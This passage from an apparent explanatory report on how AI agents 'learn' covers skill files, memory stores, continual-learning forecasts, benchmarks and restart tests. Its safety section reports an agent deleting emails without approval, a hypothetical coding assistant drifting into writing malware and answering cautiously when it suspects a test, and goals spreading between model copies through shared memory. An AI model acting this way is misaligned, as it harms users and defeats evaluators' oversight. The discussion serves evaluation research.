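| The same attempts, unlabelled | +1.0 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Skills from experience helped a little, provided that the writer knew which attempts had succeeded. Without those labels, no improvement was clearly different from zero. Even the unlabelled attempts came from tasks that Kang and colleagues had chosen because the agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed them. A company that cannot grade its agents' work could not choose tasks this way. ACE had the same difficulty on the financial filings, where it had no correct answers to learn from.

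The two studies used tasks that are too different for their results to show that people write skills several times better than agents do. SkillsBench selected tasks where skills could help, while Kang and colleagues used whole benchmarks that other researchers had built, and a single skill had to serve many tasks. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same records and test their skills on the same new tasks.

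### Skills that stay closed

A good skill does nothing if the agent never opens it. Liu and colleagues reran 84 of the SkillsBench tasks under conditions closer to ordinary use, including a search through 34,198 real skills from public collections. These are the pass rates for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Skills available | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with orders to load them all | 55.4 |
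| Curated skills, agent decides | 51.2 |
| Curated skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5 |
| Agent searches a collection that includes the curated skills | 40.1 |
| Agent searches a collection without them | 38.4 |
| No skills | 35.4 |

When the agent could decide what to load, it loaded all the curated skills in only 49 per cent of runs, and in 31 per cent when irrelevant skills were mixed in. When two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, had to search a collection that lacked the curated skills, they did slightly worse than with no skills. They may have wasted effort on advice that did not fit the task.

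Li and colleagues, however, concluded that finding skills is usually not the bottleneck. In SkillsBench, Claude Code opened at least one of a task's skills in 68 per cent of runs, close to the 62 per cent that Liu and colleagues found with a slightly older model. The conclusions differ mostly because of the setting. The agent lost 4 of the 20 points that skills could add when it was left to choose with only the right skills available, and 12 when it had to pick them out from others.

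Opening a skill also does not guarantee that it helps the agent. Kimi loaded skills in 86 per cent of runs, but did no better when told to load them all. Having the agent adapt the skills it found to the task before starting helped more. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general agent test that comes with no curated skills, searching for skills and adapting them raised Opus 4.6's score from 57.7 to 65.5 per cent.

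### Who learned?

Suppose the office user gets tired of correcting dates and adds a line about them to CLAUDE.md. The harness loads the line, the model follows it, and the dates in later letters are correct. But the user noticed the error, worked out the rule and wrote it down, so it is unclear whether the assistant learned.

If only the model counts as the learner, it has learned nothing that lasts. Its weights have not changed, and without the file it would put the month first again. It learns in context each morning, in Lampinen and colleagues' wide sense of the term, but loses that learning at every restart. Schmidt and Bjork's approach of removing the help leads to the same conclusion about the agents in SkillsBench. Without the skills, Opus 4.7 goes back to passing 43 per cent of the tasks, however often it has used those skills.

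Mitchell's definition of learning requires the improvement to come from experience. With curated skills, the system made up of the model, harness and file performs better, but the people who wrote the skills drew on their own expertise, so the system did not learn from anything it had done. Scott likewise did not count it as learning when someone performs better with a new razor blade. With an ACE playbook, the same model made the attempts, drew the lessons and wrote the entries, so the system improved through its own experience.

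Readers can't tell from the file alone whether a person or the system wrote a note. "Put the day before the month" might be a line the user typed or a fact that Mem0 extracted from a correction. In the second case, the user supplied the rule but the system selected it for storage, so it seems fair to say that the system learned it from the user.

An agent that needs the file in every session is more like the clerk who cannot do the job without the notebook than like a pupil who learns a rule from a teacher. One could object that this standard is too strict, because the pupil has still learned the rule even though the teacher worked it out, and reading a file is an experience too. But we expect the pupil to manage eventually without the teacher's note.

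Sometimes it is best to say that the whole team learned, including the user. The team made mistakes with dates, and because of those mistakes it now gets them right. This description avoids deciding whether the file belongs to the model, and it credits the user for the part that took some thought. But it reveals little about what the assistant could do by itself. If the user left, the line about dates would still be in the file, but nobody would add new lines.

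A team can also improve without anyone in it learning something new. The person who wrote the flood skill already knew the method, and the skill only made that knowledge available to the agents. People may also do part of the work when an agent writes its own skills. In the study of mined skills, Kang and colleagues wrote the standing instructions for the skill writer, and the benchmarks' graders supplied the labels that accounted for most of the difference in results on support requests.

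The improvement also cannot always be divided between the skills and the harness. In SkillsBench, Opus 4.7 passed 42.1 per cent of tasks without skills in a harness called OpenHands. Switching only the harness, to Claude Code, raised that by about 1 point, adding only skills raised it by 11, and doing both raised it by 19. The extra 7 points came from the combination, perhaps because Claude Code makes better use of skills. Each figure is based on 261 runs and has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the size of this extra gain is very uncertain. But the same skill files added 25.7 points for one combination of model and harness and only 4.1 for another, so the improvement cannot be due entirely to whoever wrote them.

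In the office's case, the user worked out the rule, and the assistant applies it whenever the harness loads the file.

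## Why claims about learning should say which kind they mean

A colleague who hears only that the office assistant has learned to write dates in the British format doesn't know whether the change is in its context, its memory store or its weights. The colleague therefore doesn't know whether to check the dates in tomorrow's letters.

The argument for being specific has three premises:

1. People use "learning" both for improvement that depends on the current context and for change that outlasts it.
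2. Either can occur without the other.
3. What to expect of the next session, of other users, of safety tests and of AI progress depends on which one occurred.

Anyone who claims that a model has learned something should specify the kind of learning if somebody will rely on the claim. A user who tells a friend "it has learned my style" doesn't need to specify, but a manager who is deciding whether to stop proofreading the model's letters needs to know whether the learning will persist after the session ends.

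### Support for the premises

Specialists commonly use "learning" in both senses. "In-context learning" is the standard name for an improvement that doesn't change a model's weights. Yet the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes deployed models that "learn nothing from their conversations with users" because their weights stay fixed.

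The term "continual learning" has the same problem, though it sounds more precise. Dwarkesh Patel, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, defines it as updating a model's weights from its use by customers. Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) proposes that agents should do it mainly by revising stored text. AI researcher Stephanie Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026) lists in-context learning and text memories among the "hacks" that now stand in for it. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it learns continually.

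The office assistant's improvement that afternoon did not last. A model can also improve between sessions without improving during any of them. Cursor, a programming software company, has a Tab feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, the model behind Tab learns from which suggestions people accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. A programmer may get better suggestions on Monday than on the previous Friday, even though the suggestions did not improve during either day's work.

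When we talk about people, the word "learning" usually covers both kinds, because someone who gets better at a task one day usually keeps some of that improvement the next. In an AI system, improvement within a session carries over to later sessions only if someone has arranged for it to, by having the harness save notes or by running more training.

The table shows how predictions differ for three kinds of change.

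| | Only the context changed | The system saved a note for one user | The developer changed the shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a restart | The improvement is gone | It returns if the harness loads the note and the model follows it | It is still there |
| Other users | No effect | No effect, unless they share the store | Everyone on that version gets it |
| Tests from before the change | They covered the same weights | They covered the same weights, but without the note | They covered an earlier model |
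| How to undo it | Start a new session | Delete the note | Restore the old weights or train again |

### Inferences that go wrong

Someone who doesn't notice that "learning" has two meanings can start an argument with one and finish it with the other. Logicians call this equivocation, and it makes several bad inferences look sound.

Improvement within a session does not by itself show that a model will do better in the next one. In a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel describes writing with a language model one passage at a time. The model's suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, and Patel rewrote them and showed it the result. It then began to make good suggestions, but it had lost its grasp of Patel's style by the end of the session. It would have been reasonable to expect a human co-writer to start better the next day, but expecting the same of the model requires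 assuming that something stored the lesson and that the next session will load it. Even then, the next session may go worse, since an agent can also save a faulty script and reuse it. Some of the improvement may also come from the user learning how to ask.

A model with frozen weights can still learn through its context and memory store. An ACE playbook, for example, raised a frozen model's average score on simulated phone apps by 17 points. Frozen weights support only the prediction that the same model, with an empty context and an empty store, will behave next month much as it does now. Even that prediction assumes the developer keeps serving the same version.

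A chatbot that remembers one user does not necessarily learn from everyone. When ChatGPT greets a returning user by name, the name can come from that user's saved memories, which don't affect other users' chats. Cursor's Tab model does learn from all its users, but it learns the same thing for all of them. Patel knew of no model that learned different things online for different users. The opposite mistake, assuming that a chat leaves no trace when memory is off, may do more harm. A separate setting controls whether OpenAI may use the chat for training.

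### Objections

One objection is that only durability matters, so there is no need to ask whether a change is in weights or in text. *Continuous learning requires durability, not weight updates*, an online note on learning theory, says the important distinction is between changes that vanish with the session and changes that do not. It credits Simon with defining learning as a "more or less permanent change" in a system's capacity to adapt, a stricter definition than the one from 1983. Under this definition, a rule in a file or a test that catches a recurring mistake would count as learning just as much as new weights.

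Letta, a company that builds agents with memory, goes further and prefers text. Besides editing a stored lesson, people can go back to an earlier version of it or carry it over to a new model. Letta treats an agent as a model $\theta$ with a context $C$, and measures its average loss over a series of tasks $T_1$ to $T_N$:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big((C_i,\theta_i),\,T_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one task. Traditional research on continual learning looks for weights $\theta_i$ that make $L$ small, while Letta looks for contexts $C_i$ that do the same.

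The argument doesn't treat weights as the only real place for learning, so most of this objection is compatible with it. A change to the weights can be the less durable kind, as when test-time training resets after one input. But two equally durable changes can still differ in important ways. If the line about dates turns out to be wrong, the user can delete it, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. If the developer replaces the model, the new one can use the same line, but it won't have the change made to the old weights.

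Letta's notation also doesn't show whether learning persists, because $C$ includes both the conversation so far and the standing instructions. A smaller $L$ may come from a part of $C$ that a restart clears. Letta expects future agents to keep new lessons as text and train the mature ones into the weights.

**A session that never ends.** Patel considers and rejects the argument that if a context window could hold a whole career, the model would never need a restart, so it would hardly matter that a restart erases everything. Employers often say that new staff need six months to become productive, so perhaps a model only needs a window that holds six months of work. *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the difference between learning within a session and learning that persists seem even smaller. It treats stored memories as functionally the same as the summaries from compaction, and expects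 them to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

Memory is one practical difficulty. Patel's figures are for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, whose attention layers store 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in the context. If a worker reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day, after 180 days the context would hold 5.4 million tokens and take up about 1.7 terabytes, roughly 12 times as much as the weights. Each worker would need a separate context. Newer designs store less per token, so memory may not be a lasting barrier. But agents also have to use a long history well, and in Froger and colleagues' programming tests, all three models did worse with a million-token window than with a smaller one.

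If someone overcame both problems, the distinction would matter less to the user of that session. It would still matter to a colleague who opened a new session, and to anyone trying to explain why the assistants in the two sessions behaved differently. Stored memories don't remove the difference either. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives an example in which Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple, while Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. In a conversation, the surrounding text would have made the remark's purpose clearer.

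Behrouz and colleagues, who proposed Nested Learning, reject a sharp division between short-term and long-term memory. In their account, even a model's original training is a form of in-context learning, with all the training data as its context, and the parts of a system differ in how often they update. In a standard transformer, they assign attention an infinite update frequency because it adapts to every token, and the feed-forward blocks a frequency of zero because they don't change in use. Their own design includes parts that update at frequencies in between.

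If parts of a model update at different speeds, "within a session" and "persistent" are regions on a scale, and a careful claim would give a duration. The scale makes it more useful to know where a change is stored, because slower parts hold knowledge for longer. Most current products use the two ends of the scale along with stored text, which fits the scale badly because a line in CLAUDE.md takes a few seconds to write and can last for years. The speed of an update also doesn't determine which users it affects.

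One objection is that neither kind is real learning, because both fall short of what people do. Someone who spends twenty years in a profession develops concepts they didn't have at the start, each built on earlier ones. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, began with random moves in chess and Go and became stronger than any human by playing against itself and changing its weights as it went. According to the objection, a frozen model with a notebook collects information but has to interpret it with the concepts it got from training. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds a related view. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far too complex for any agent to finish learning it in advance.

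Language models get much of their ability from predicting what people wrote, so they may copy what experts know without copying how experts learned it. Suppose a network learns to predict AlphaZero's moves at every stage of AlphaZero's training. It could learn to play like the beginner or like the champion. But to imitate the improvement itself with its own weights frozen, it would have to reproduce the effect of a huge number of weight updates just by reading a record of games, which a transformer of practical size is unlikely to be able to do.

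One answer is that this sets the bar arbitrarily high, since a system that keeps acquiring and using facts is still learning in the ordinary sense, even if it never invents a new science. Another is that frozen weights can't be the whole problem. If twenty years of weight updates gave a model deep new concepts, the developer could freeze a copy the next day, and the copy would still have them.

Recent results in mathematics suggest that models can do a lot with the concepts they already have. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) notes that an AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The same essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI systems can find profound new fields of enquiry. According to the objection, frozen models can't build such fields, and whether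 they can is still an open question. Either way, the objection depends on the difference between what accumulates in a system and what is only in its context. Anyone who accepts it should want claims about learning to be more specific, including about whether the system gained a fact or a new way of thinking.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Much of the public debate about continual learning concerns how soon AI will match people at most work. In a June 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel named the lack of continual learning as a main reason to expect this to take longer than many AI researchers thought. He argued, roughly, that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements. A model loses all this when the session ends, he said, and written instructions are a poor replacement, so a model may be unable to do a job even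 if it can do most of the tasks involved.

Patel compared the situation to a saxophone teacher who lets each pupil try once, sends the pupil away at the first mistake, and gives the next one written notes. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does. Its value would then jump, because copies in different jobs could pool what they learned.

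Patel said that models become "kinda smart and useful" partway through a session, so a better score for in-context learning is not evidence against his argument. The relevant evidence is about whether tacit knowledge can survive a restart, and so far it is mixed. Skills written by people raise pass rates considerably on suitable tasks, but the memory systems in MemoryBench often did no better than a plain search.

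Critics attacked different steps:

- Some point to an overhang, meaning abilities that models already have but that people haven't yet put to use. Firms could reorganise work around what models do well instead of waiting for one that fits an existing job. This accepts that models forget and disputes how much it matters to the economy.
- Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that for most useful tasks something other than learning on the job holds models back. Greenblatt also saw no difference in kind between reinforcement learning and the way people learn at work. Models are worse at judging their own results and learn less from each attempt, but both are improving.
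- Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects, a newsletter, that developers need only keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human continual learning.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, agreed that the obstacle was real but expected it to fall sooner, with even odds by the end of 2028. Once AI could write code better than any person, it would speed up AI research, and continual learning would be one of the results.

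Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever shared Patel's view of the problem, while Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei was more optimistic.

Patel's forecast then changed. A passage from a December 2025 essay, quoted in the comments at Dwarkesh Podcast, predicts gradual progress, with human level another five to ten years away. In June 2026 Patel called learning on the job the next big breakthrough. Patel wrote that AI companies use 30 to 50 per cent of their computing power to serve users, and that none of this work improves the model. Patel suggested that by the end of 2027 a user might work with an AI for a week and then give it a thumbs up, after which the developer would distil what it had learned into the weights.

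In November 2026, Patel came to expect AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Continual learning was still unsolved, but AI's progress in mathematics and the prospect of AI doing AI research had changed Patel's mind. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still maintains that missing learning abilities make models less productive, writing that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

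These positions are consistent once we specify which kind of learning is missing. A video editor has to remember in March what the client disliked in January, and a model that can't do so is a poor editor. But AI progress can come from new models, since each release delivers its improvements to every user through the weights, even if no copy remembers anything from the day before. So the lack of learning on the job can be a serious obstacle to using AI for some work but only a modest obstacle to developing the next generation. Kokotajlo had told Patel something close to this seventeen months earlier.

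Saying which kind of learning is meant doesn't settle when AI will reach a given level of ability. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50 per cent chance that AIs will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

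Researchers also disagree, on technical grounds, about how far frequent small releases can replace learning on the job. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (September 2026) interviewed John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, who all work on training models. According to 张's Chinese-language account, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that a model given hundreds of small updates for a single company begins to lose its general abilities. This happens with both supervised fine-tuning and distillation. Reinforcement learning does less damage but adds little new knowledge. The three expected the gap between releases to shrink from months to days and eventually to hours, at which point they would consider continual learning solved.

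Context may help reduce forgetting. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* describes tests of the idea that a model needs less extensive changes to its weights if it can tell from context which task it is doing.

### Safety tests of a system that keeps changing

Before releasing a model, developers test what it can do and whether it refuses dangerous requests, and they publish the results in a model card. Chan points out that these tests describe a static model. If the weights keep changing after release, nobody can assume the results still hold, and the tests are too expensive to run constantly. The same applies to the training that makes a model helpful and safe, which is a large part of the cost of building it. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model and updates it every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

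The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that evaluators test a model $M$, but users later interact with changed versions, $M'$ and then $M''$. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that refuses to write malware when evaluators ask. After release, users sometimes push back on a refusal. Some are security professionals with a good reason, and many others are annoyed developers. If CodeBot's weights adjust to what satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. It could also learn hacking techniques from legitimate discussions, or learn to answer more cautiously when a question sounds like a test.

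The initiative says that an evaluation of such a system has a half-life. An invented figure shows how this could work. Suppose that each update has one chance in a thousand of undoing a particular refusal, that updates are independent, and that nothing restores the refusal afterwards. The chance that it survives $n$ updates is then

$$0.999^{\,n}$$

which falls to one half at about 693 updates. With one update every five hours, that takes 144 days.

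CodeBot is hypothetical, but ordinary fine-tuning already has effects of this kind. Chan quotes research finding that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety training. In another of Chan's examples, training on a small collection of web text turned GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, back into something like a base model, the kind a developer has before training it to act as an assistant. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes the underlying change as the loss of a last-mover advantage. At present, developers can do safety training last, so no later training undoes it. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, adds that a person's use of a model could bring back behaviour the developer had removed, which would complicate regulations that governments are only now writing.

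A frozen model with a memory store keeps the weights that evaluators tested, but they may have tested it with an empty store, and six months of notes can change how it behaves. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, compaction alone led an agent to delete emails without approval, with no change to its weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also raises the possibility that goals could spread between copies of a model through a shared memory.

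If a product learns by accumulating notes, evaluators can load the notes, repeat the tests and delete any that caused the problem. If its weights have changed, they need access to the new weights, and they may be able to remove the bad behaviour only by going back to an old version, which also loses the improvements. An evaluator who hears that a product "learns from its users" should therefore ask what that learning changes before deciding what to test.

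Testing more often could help, but if the results feed back into training, the model may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Chan suggests several methods that might still work. Classifiers can check a system while people use it. Probes, which read the model's internal activity, perform about as well as classifiers built from language models and need far less computation. Metamorphic testing checks that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes, so it can work even when the right answer changes over time. For example, it could check that a driverless car obeys the traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even if the laws themselves have changed. According to Chan, nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning, and they probably won't be enough by themselves.

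The Oxford initiative proposes logging what a system learns and limiting how far it may drift before it needs retesting. It also hopes researchers will learn to check whether the internal mechanisms behind a refusal have survived an update, though current methods for finding such mechanisms assume that the model doesn't change.

A model can be updated often and still be tested before each release. 张 reports that O'Neill's example in the September discussion was Composer, Cursor's coding model. Every five hours, Cursor tests an updated version on an internal benchmark, deploys it if it has improved and discards it if it hasn't. With a benchmark that measures only coding, however, a version that had improved at coding but stopped refusing to write malware would still be deployed.

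## Testing whether a change survives a restart

A common way to measure what a system has gained from experience is to run the same tasks with and without a history, as Froger and colleagues did with long sessions. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems this way. The benchmark, released in June 2026, is separate from CL-bench, where a model has to learn from a text supplied with each task.

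### Tasks that share a hidden structure

A sequence of tasks can test whether a model learns from experience only if the tasks share something the model doesn't already know. Asawa and colleagues therefore built sequences of tasks around facts they had invented or disguised. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. The researchers shortened the column names, so that "price" became "prc", and stored prices in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments.

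The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after $q$ queries scores $1 - q/15$, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that remembers which table holds the electronics reviews may need one query instead of three, which raises its score from 0.80 to 0.93. After question 20 the researchers change the database, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

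In the other five sequences, agents fix bugs in two Python projects, map radio transmitters, estimate survival from studies of a fictional disease, play poker against opponents with fixed habits, and forecast furniture sales. There are 301 tasks altogether. Two or three specialists reviewed each sequence to check that experience with the early tasks should help with the later ones.

### Gain

For each task $t$, the gain is the score with history minus the same system's score when it starts afresh:

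$$g_t = r_t^{\text{history}} - r_t^{\text{fresh}}$$

A rising score is poor evidence of learning, because the later tasks may simply be easier. Gain avoids this problem, since an easy task raises both scores. To compare sequences with different scoring rules, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the most that the system could have gained:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{history}} - \bar r^{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{fresh}}}$$

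On the database questions, for example, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 scored 22.05 out of 40 with its history and 8.20 without it. That is a gain of 13.85 points, or 43.6 per cent of the 31.80 points it could have gained.

The table gives the normalised gain across all six sequences for seven of the systems, with 95 per cent confidence intervals and the cost of a full run. "Plain context" means the system keeps the whole conversation in its context. "Notepad" means the model keeps running notes.

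| System | Model | Gain (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |

The best system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. ACE was the most expensive of the 12 systems and gained much less than plain context with the same model. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context does better than systems built to manage memory. That holds for ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 gained as much as plain context when both used GPT-5.4.

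The order of the top systems is also uncertain, because their intervals overlap. The intervals are probably too narrow, too. The researchers ran each system five times with its history but only once without it, and the intervals leave out the noise from that single run.

Access to history sometimes made performance worse. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad finished about 202 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) behind the same model without notes. In the sales sequence, one agent decided it had forecast too many king-size beds in New York, so it predicted flat sales for the next five years. When its score fell from 0.945 to 0.936, it switched to predicting growth of about 16 per cent a year. It had several years of data but reacted mostly to the latest result.

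In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same 12 systems, all with models released by April. Newer models may do much better. Plain context and Claude Code are tied at 24.1 per cent with Sonnet 4.6. The GPT-5.4 notepad is listed with a gain of 15.6 per cent, twice the figure in the paper, so the ranking further down is unsettled too.

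### Stability and plasticity

Each sequence consists of one or more variants, which are stretches where the environment stays the same. The database before the change is one variant, and the database after it is another. Asawa and colleagues split the gain into two parts:

$$\hat g = f_B\,\frac{\bar r_B^{\text{history}} - \bar r_B^{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{fresh}}} + f_W\,\frac{\bar r_W^{\text{history}} - \bar r_W^{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{fresh}}}$$

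Here $B$ is the first task of each variant and $W$ is all the others, while $f_B$ and $f_W$ are their shares of the sequence. The first part, stability, is how much old knowledge helps when the environment has just changed. The second, plasticity, is how much the system gains after some feedback in the new conditions.

Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability, while plain context and Claude Code had the highest plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain context had almost no stability, so they gained mostly from repeated exposure to the same variant. These figures depend on few tasks. Only two of the 40 database questions are the first in their variant, and one of them is the first question overall, when the agent has no history to use.

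Stability does not measure persistence, because the conversation stays open when the variant changes. An agent can have high stability and still lose everything it learned when the session ends.

### Why a gain may not survive a restart

The same limit applies to the gain itself. With plain context, the system kept its entire conversation. Claude Code and Codex also worked through each sequence in a single conversation, which their harnesses compacted as it grew. As in Froger and colleagues' study, no system built up a history and then had it removed. A gain of 25.4 per cent is therefore evidence that the system used its history, but it does not show what would remain after a restart.

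The following predictions are inferred from the design and are not findings of Asawa and colleagues. If a tester closed the conversation after question 40 and asked question 41 in a new one, a system with plain context and no memory store would have nothing to carry over, so its score should fall back to the fresh level. Claude Code might do better if it had written notes. Mem0, ACE and the notepad pass notes from task to task, so more of their gain should survive, provided that the notes produced it.

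Saved files make a restart test harder to interpret. In the sales sequence, the working folder carries over from one forecast to the next, so an agent can save its data and even a trained forecasting model there. In the programming sequence, each bug comes in a new container, an isolated copy of the software environment, so saved files don't carry over. A restart that kept the working folder might therefore reduce an agent's performance only a little on sales forecasting but a lot on bug fixing.

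In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to other benchmarks. They write that some keep earlier content visible to the model, while others let state carry over from task to task without interruption. In both cases, the score mixes persistent learning with the effect of text still in the context.

### A restart test, step by step

The remedy is to clear the context before the final test and put back one store at a time. A tester could do it like this:

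1. Fix the model version, the harness and its settings.
2. List every store that could carry something over. This includes saved transcripts, the memory store, skills, files in the working folder, records in connected applications and the weights.
3. Measure the fresh score, with every store in its original state.
4. Let the system work through a series of practice tasks. At the end, save a copy of every store and of the open session, then measure the score with the session still open.
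5. Start a new session with an empty context. Restore one store from the copy and measure the score. Then start again from an empty context with the next store, and finally with none.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with other practice tasks and in a different order.

The test tasks should be new ones of the same kind as the practice tasks. If the office assistant practised on a letter to Mrs Patel, it could write that letter again by copying the old one. Every condition should also get the same test tasks, as in Rescorla's common test for learning.

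Unlike a psychologist studying people, someone testing an AI system can make several identical copies of its stored data, use one for each condition and delete it afterwards. This keeps one test from becoming practice for the next.

Suppose the test gives these results, which are invented:

| Condition | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Fresh | 50 |
| End of the session | 70 |
| After a restart, with notes | 62 |
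| After a restart, with notes wiped | 50 |

The system improved by 20 points during the session. After the restart it kept 12 of them with its notes and none without them, so the notes preserved 60 per cent of the improvement:

$$\frac{62 - 50}{70 - 50} = 0.6$$

The other 8 points depended on the context. The session may have contained useful details that never reached the notes, or the notes may have been harder to follow than the original corrections. Comparing the notes with the transcript would help to tell which.

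Detecting these differences reliably takes many tasks. With 100 separate test tasks in each condition, the gap between 62 and 50 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 14 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With 400 tasks in each, the margin falls to about 7 points. Using the same tasks in both conditions and comparing the results in pairs usually narrows the margin further.

### When the wiped score stays high

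If the system scores 56 per cent with its notes wiped, the tester first has to repeat the test, since a 6-point difference could easily be noise. The tester then gives the same tasks on the same day to a copy of the system that has never practised. If the unpractised copy also scores 56, the test tasks are easier than the earlier ones, or the developer has changed the model. If it scores 50, something from the practice has survived outside the notes.

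A change that survives a restart may be held in a store that the tester left off the list, such as a script in the working folder, or in the weights. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes both its stored skills and its weights. A language model writes new skills from failed tasks, and these take effect at once. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights while the user is away. It starts during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or when the user's calendar shows a meeting.

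Over a series of simulated workdays, the full system raised the accuracy of the model Kimi-K2.5 from 21.4 to 40.6 per cent. If a tester deleted only the agent's skills, the trained weights would remain, and the score might stay well above 21.4. To get a score for a fresh agent, the tester would also have to restore the original weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* likewise says that resetting any system that learns in its weights requires more than deleting a database.

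The weights may have changed lastingly even if the wiped score is exactly 50, because the change could still show up as savings, meaning that the system relearns the tasks faster than it first learned them. But if the weights are frozen and every store is back in its original state, there can be no savings, because the system is the same as it was before the practice.

The score with notes also needs a check, because almost any sensible advice might raise it. The survey recommends two further comparisons. One gives the system its full history instead of notes, which tests whether selecting and organising the material helps. The other gives it a fixed reference text, which tests whether notes from its own experience work better. Two of the studies below used a third comparison, in which the system received notes from unrelated work.

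### Tests that clear the context

PAST-Bench comes closest to the full procedure. It contains 204 episodes in 26 groups, and each episode is a new session with an empty context. In an early episode, a user might give the agent a rule or correct an old one. In a later episode, the agent needs the rule but isn't told it again. Xue and colleagues run the later episodes once with access to what the agent stored earlier and once without it. The gain is the difference between the two results.

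The table shows the gains for four of the seven models tested with an agent called Hermes. The figures are averages of three runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Facts | Procedures | Looking things up | Updates | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.36 | +0.20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.33 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.33 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.18 | +0.17 |
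| MiniMax-M2.7 | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.13 |

All four models did better with their stored state, so some improvement survives a restart. They gained far more from single facts than from multi-step procedures, which fits Ai and colleagues' results in MemoryBench. The lookup column tests whether an agent consults its store at the right moment, not whether it learns from experience, because the researchers put the material in the store themselves.

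Xue and colleagues added control episodes to test other explanations for a gain. Some removed the earlier state, and others contained irrelevant information, an outdated memory or the wrong skill. A gain counted as evidence only if it was larger than these controls could explain. They also checked the logs for signs that the agent wrote the right note and later read it. Hermes and another agent, nanobot, had the same overall gain of 0.13, but evidence of this kind was clearer for Hermes (0.64) than for nanobot (0.57).

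The benchmark has no condition in which the session stays open, so it can't measure how much is lost in a restart. In the invented example, this would mean having the 62 and the 50 but not the 70.

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) uses the same two conditions with many more tasks. It tests DualPM, a method that writes one list of lessons from successes and another from failures. The researchers invented four users, including a student and a budget-conscious shopper, each with a series of 200 requests. A request could need ten or more calls to different tools, which the agent first had to find by searching.

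The agent handled the requests in blocks of 20. Its notes stayed fixed within a block and were all it carried over from earlier requests. After each block, a language model reviewed the attempts without seeing the correct answers and revised the notes, keeping at most ten in each list. Each request therefore tested notes written before the agent had seen that request. The first block had no notes, so excluding it left 180 requests per user, or 720 for each condition.

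| Notes | Correct answers (%) | Required tool calls made correctly (%) | Turns per request |
|---|---|---|---|
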